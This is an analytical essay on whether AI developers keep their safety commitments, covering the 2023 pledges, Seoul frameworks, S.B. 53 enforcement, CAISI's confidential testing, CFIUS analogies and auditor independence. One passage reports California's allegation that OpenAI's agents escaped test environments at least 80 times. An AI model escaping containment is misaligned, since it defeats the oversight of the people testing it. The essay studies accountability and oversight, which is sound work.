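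A public law does not fully solve the problem either. Rost rates the EU's AI Act as "strained" on legitimacy and non-domination, even though an elected parliament approved it. This is partly because critics accused the drafters of the Act's code of practice of giving industry better access than they gave civil society groups. The public had some influence over the Act and its code, but much less than the companies did.

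Because officials represent the public, they can reasonably negotiate technical details, such as the schedule for testing one model, without giving citizens their own seat. Governments buy aircraft and make many security arrangements on this basis. Representation is a weaker reason to leave citizens out of the main choices, including which dangers the government tests for and whether it can delay a release, because those choices decide how much risk the public will bear. Voters also cannot judge how well officials represented them if they never see what was agreed.

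The White House had only 60 days, so it could not have copied the EU code's long drafting process. But after the first month it could have published a two-page outline, without the classified threshold, and given people two weeks to comment. Small developers could then have asked whether the framework covered open models.

### Evidence of free consent and equal treatment

The best evidence of free consent would be a developer that declined the White House review without penalty, meaning that it kept its federal contracts, received no unusual directives and could still join later. Outsiders cannot look for such a company because the White House has not published the names of those that joined. Publishing the names would help, but a journalist would still have to find out whether each absent company had refused or had never been invited.

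Anthropic's case only partly shows what happens to a developer that refuses government terms. After it refused the Pentagon's terms, the company kept its agreement with CAISI, reportedly attended the August briefing and signed the Accord in September, so refusing one part of the government did not exclude it everywhere. But the clause it refused was about military use, and officials might respond differently to a developer that refused to submit a model for testing.

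Records of the negotiations would provide more direct evidence. The emails in the Anthropic case show which terms each side proposed, and a witness described Hegseth's threats at the February meeting. Outsiders know these details only because the company sued. For the testing agreements, CAISI could publish a short account of which changes developers requested and whether it accepted them, without revealing anything about a model. If every developer had accepted the government's first draft unchanged, that would suggest that they bargained very little or that the draft was already very good.

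Judging whether the government treats companies equally requires comparing companies in similar positions. Two cases from June 2026 may allow such a comparison. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive but, according to Protect Democracy, negotiated limits on distribution with OpenAI later that month. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or officials may have learned from the first case to negotiate earlier. To determine whether officials applied the same criteria to both companies, an inspector general or congressional committee would need the test results for both companies' models, the dates officials received them and the criteria for imposing restrictions. It could examine the results in private and publish its finding.

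## Whether commitments are kept, and who can tell

To hold a developer to a safety commitment, somebody has to know what it promised, see what it did, judge whether the two match, and impose a consequence if they don't. Different people may do these things. For example, an employee may know that a promised test never took place, while only the attorney general can sue over it.

| | Who knows the promise | Who sees the conduct | Who judges the gap | Who can impose a consequence |
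|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's S.B. 53** | Anyone | The developer; the attorney general, by investigating; the public, through required reports | The attorney general, then a court | The attorney general, through a court |
| **EU AI Act** | Anyone | The developer; the AI Office, which can demand documents or evaluate a model | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | The Commission |
| **Published pledge** | Anyone | The developer; the public, if the developer discloses it | Anyone, but without an agreed method | Customers, investors and journalists; a state, if the pledge misled the public |
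| **CAISI agreement** | CAISI and the developer | Both, for the testing; otherwise mainly the developer | CAISI and the developer | CAISI, by complaining or ending the arrangement |

Publishing a commitment lets anyone see what a developer promised. It helps less with checking whether the developer kept the promise, because developers do most of the relevant work in private, whatever form their promises take. The 2023 pledges are a good test of how much outsiders can verify from a public text without a right to inspect.

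### The score for the 2023 pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on those pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They covered all sixteen companies that had joined, including Apple, which joined only in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "Internal red-teaming" and "Insider threat detection program". A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had taken that measure, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

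The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's ordinary business. If they are right, the scores partly measure what companies would have done without any pledge.

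Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who find flaws, at 34.4%. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, overstates performance because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points without having to do anything.

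All these scores depend on public evidence. The companies promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept the other seven commitments. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not disclose it. Companies have a good reason to keep secret how they guard model weights. But for each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

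The method could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53.3% therefore measures disclosure, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

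Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with governments, because they had signed unpublished memoranda with the American testing centre in August 2024. The researchers could confirm from the announcement that the memoranda existed and allowed access to models, but not that either company had delivered a model on time, so they gave both companies a point for signing.

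The study's evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before any of the American state laws and before the models now on sale. Its main recommendation is still useful: companies should report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

### Frameworks and deadlines after Seoul

Under the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, METR listed published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had joined by then. The eight missing from the list include IBM, Mistral and Zhipu.ai, though some of them may have published documents that METR did not count as frontier safety policies.

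Elon Musk's xAI partly met the deadline. It published a draft at the time of the summit and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that May 2025 deadline and published the finished framework in August. Outsiders noticed the delay because xAI had put the date in a public document.

Some of the twelve frameworks also leave out things that the Seoul text asked for. In METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not. Every signatory had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but only eight frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's development. Those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. Such omissions leave outsiders with no way to predict when a company would stop, though they don't prove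 that it would break its promise.

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google. The company released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In an open letter in August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had earlier explained the delay by saying the first release was experimental.

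Both sides could read the promise and knew the dates, but still disagreed about whether Google had broken it. The Seoul text includes a commitment to public transparency but doesn't specify when a report on a new model is due or whether an experimental release counts. S.B. 53 is clearer. It requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new model, and it defines "deploy". A developer could still dispute whether an experimental release meets the definition, but a court could decide the question.

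These disputes predate the state laws. S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework and follow it. The law does not cover every Seoul signatory, since some have too little revenue or do not train models above its threshold.

### Enforcement of the published laws

The first prominent accusation under S.B. 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own published framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. The Midas Project replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose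 its own plan and change it.

The Midas Project had the framework, the release date and OpenAI's published account of the model, so it could argue publicly, without official help, that they did not match. But it could not demand internal records or sue for the penalty. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than S.B. 53. Press accounts of the case do not mention S.B. 53 among his claims, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices in general, so the state could still use a breach of S.B. 53 to support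 its case.

The older laws may offer better remedies. S.B. 53 allows civil penalties, but its penalty clause does not let the attorney general stop a dangerous practice. In the new case, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

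The case also shows how a voluntary statement can have legal consequences. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office claims OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The office argues in part that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while its agents were escaping from the test environment. An assurance made only to CAISI cannot mislead customers, because they never hear it. Publishing a promise therefore gives a state a possible way to enforce it, even when the promise itself carries no penalty. It also gives companies a reason to publish less, a drawback that defenders of private agreements stress.

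No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent report.

Bonta's office struggled to learn what had happened, even with legal powers. It opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. According to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop, the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state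 says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI had not fully answered a subpoena after about seven weeks. A court can now order it to hand over more. CAISI has no subpoena power, so a developer that gave it a partial answer would not face a court order to provide the rest.

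S.B. 53's duty to report critical incidents is harder for outsiders to check than its duty to publish a framework. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot see whether OpenAI filed one about the Hugging Face incident or any of the others that might qualify.

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It must gather evidence and hear the provider before it imposes a fine, and it need not announce its first request for documents. The procedure is similar under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened its case against X under that law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. A fine under the AI Act within four months would have been remarkably quick, so the absence of one would be poor evidence either that providers comply or that the Commission is timid.

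### What the testing institutes publish

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments of models, including the joint reports with UK AISI in 2024. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause publication while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI continued to test models internally.

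The pause seems to have outlasted its stated reason. Officials finished the White House testing framework by 1 August, and members of Congress began asking for an explanation that month, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Officials may have a good reason to withhold a report on a model's ability to attack computer systems, but that reason would not apply to a note confirming that a company had supplied its model on the agreed date.

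When a government can withdraw the only official notice of an agreement, outsiders may struggle to show that the agreement was made. In May, a week after the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing, the announcement disappeared from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, though sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered it. News outlets had already reported the agreements by then.

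CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Officials removed Collin Burns in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over temporarily. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

In October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press's sources described the new reporting line as informal. One of the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing would therefore supervise some of its staff. That isn't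 evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but if someone did, the public would have no published assessment to compare with the developer's account.

The centre's budget limits how much it can check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a little over a sixth of UK AISI's. The $15 million includes the usual allocation and half of a two-year $10 million loan. Transformer also reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

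This difference may partly explain whose findings appear in developers' own documents. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none that CAISI had found. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found fewer or reported them privately and asked the companies not to mention them.

UK AISI also publishes more under its own name. In December 2025, for example, it issued a report on trends in frontier AI that drew on its tests of more than 30 models. Pooled results like these help the public understand how quickly dangerous abilities are growing, but they are of little use for checking a particular company's promise, because they don't show whether that company supplied its model before release or fixed the problems the testers found.

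Good testing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government restricted it in June, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. CAISI could evaluate the model, but other officials had the power to act, and nobody in the government or at the companies had to follow its advice.

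### Why no one can calculate a compliance rate

A compliance rate is the number of promises kept divided by the number that fell due. An outsider can calculate one for the Seoul frameworks by counting the twenty promises and looking for twenty documents. For CAISI's agreements, the public knows that NIST reported more than 40 evaluations in May 2026, but not how many were due. Compliance would be complete if the agreements required 40 by then, but only about half if they required 80. The agreements may also set no fixed number, in which case a developer could supply one model a year without breaching them.

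Even a public list of tested models would not show whether a developer had kept its promises. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, promised to supply each new model to CAISI 30 days before release, without safeguards, and to fix any severe flaw. It then supplied a model 20 days late, with the safeguards on, and fixed the flaw. Larkfield broke two promises and kept one, but the list would show only that CAISI had tested the model.

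None of this is evidence that developers break their agreements. Outsiders would hear nothing if a company kept every term of a confidential agreement, and usually nothing if it broke one. A lack of reported breaches is slightly reassuring only because some breaches leak. In 2024, for example, Politico reported that three of four developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised.

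Hearing of no breach can be only slight evidence that a developer is keeping a private agreement. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers keep 50 of 100 private agreements and break the other 50, and that one breach in five leaks. Ten breaches become public, leaving 90 agreements that outsiders hear nothing about, 40 of which are broken. An outsider who initially put the chance of a breach at 50% should therefore lower it only to about 44% after hearing nothing.

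The government could publish how often companies keep their commitments without naming them or publishing the terms of their agreements. Each year, CAISI could report how many models its partners had agreed to supply, how many arrived on time, and how many severe findings remained unfixed at release. Somebody outside CAISI would need to check the figures, because their accuracy would depend on CAISI's honesty.

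A congressional committee could read the agreements and CAISI's records in private and publish only the totals. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August, asking for a reply within 30 days and arguing that a rigorous process ultimately needs a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They were in the minority and could not force the administration to answer. Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January 2027 they will control the committees, which can issue subpoenas.

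### What foreign-investment agreements suggest

The United States already has confidential, legally binding security agreements with companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. If a deal creates a security risk that safeguards could reduce, the committee may let it go ahead under a mitigation agreement. The agreement might bar foreign staff from seeing customers' data or require the company to appoint a government-approved security officer.

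As with CAISI's agreements, the public generally cannot read these, and the law exempts the companies' filings from FOIA. But a statute authorises these agreements, officials can visit the company's premises, and many agreements require outside monitors or auditors who report to the government. A company that breaks its agreement can owe $5 million per violation, or the value of the transaction if that is higher.

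The committee has used these powers. In August 2024 the Treasury disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had signed an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. The government enforced the agreement and published the company's name and a summary of its violations, even though the agreement itself stayed confidential.

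The committee's longer record is less impressive. It was created in 1975 but imposed only two penalties before 2023, then six in 2023 and 2024. Outsiders could not tell whether the earlier penalties were so few because companies had complied or because officials had rarely looked for breaches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2024 that the number of agreements the committee had to monitor had grown, but that the committee did not regularly discuss whether its member agencies had enough staff for the work. The committee also had no documented process for agreeing promptly on how to respond to a violation. Having statutory powers did not ensure that officials used them consistently.

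Telecom security agreements are legally binding and usually public. A foreign-owned carrier needs the Federal Communications Commission's permission to offer international service in the United States. The Justice Department and other agencies may first ask the carrier for security promises. These promises normally go into the commission's public files, and the carrier must fulfil them as a condition of its licence.

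China Telecom's American subsidiary gave such promises in 2007, including one to protect its American customers' records from unauthorised access. In 2020 a Senate investigation found that the government had made only two site visits to the company since then. The commission revoked the company's permission in 2021, partly because the company had broken some of these promises. Anyone could read the promises during those fourteen years, but the public could not inspect the company's systems, and the officials who could seldom did.

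The two cases suggest that legal backing matters more than publication for penalizing a broken commitment. T-Mobile paid a large penalty under an agreement whose text outsiders could not read, while a published pledge such as Seoul's carries no penalty. Inspection depended on staff, routine visits and reports, rather than on legal backing or publication. CAISI would also need these resources if Congress gave its agreements legal force.

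A foreign buyer accepts a mitigation agreement because the president can otherwise block the deal, and a carrier accepts security terms because it needs a licence. But CAISI controls nothing that a developer needs to release a model. Copying the inspections and penalties without that leverage might deter some developers from signing, so Congress would probably have to make participation compulsory as well.

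Publication still helps in a system with legal backing, because it lets outsiders check on the officials. The Senate investigators could tell the public which promises the government had failed to monitor. The GAO did something similar for CFIUS without publishing the agreements, because it had access to confidential records. An auditor with similar access could examine CAISI's agreements without waiting for them to become public or legally binding.

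### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Outside auditors could examine a developer's conduct without making its secrets public. The six signatories of the Accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. The usefulness of the audits depends largely on who selects the auditors and who receives the findings.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
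| **Auditor under the Accord** | The company | Presumably the company | Nothing that the text requires |
| **Auditor in Illinois, from 2028** | The company | The company | A summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| **METR's reviews of unreleased models** | The company and METR, by agreement | METR takes no fee but gets free use of some models | METR's report, which the company may have to approve |
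| **Monitor under a CFIUS agreement** | Usually the company, with the government's approval | The company | Nothing; the reports go to the government |

An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, such as running a test or restricting access to the weights, while an evaluator examines what the model can do and how it behaves. An accounting firm could learn to do these audits fairly quickly, but evaluations need specialists, who are scarce. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so two signatories could keep the same promise by hiring people who do quite different work.

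Evaluators now work mostly on terms that developers set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

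Outsiders know these details because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio's disclosure showed that OpenAI had given it less time than agreed, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon. The public cannot get this kind of information about CAISI's tests.

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. An evaluator that published a harsh report might lose early access to the next model. METR also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

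A large consulting firm depends less on access to models, but it may have other business with the developer to protect. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That access could let them notice skipped tests that a visitor would miss. But Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to other businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

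Strict rules against such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed. Someone who knows how to test a frontier model has often worked at a company that builds one. A rule could instead require auditors to disclose their ties, bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and let a public body veto each appointment.

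Companies pay for CFIUS's monitors, but the government approves each monitor and receives its reports, so a company cannot simply withhold a bad one. If the Accord worked the same way, CAISI or another agency would approve each auditor and receive its full findings, while the company would publish a summary. The signatories have not agreed to that. Until they do, a company's board may be the only body outside its management that learns the company failed its audit.
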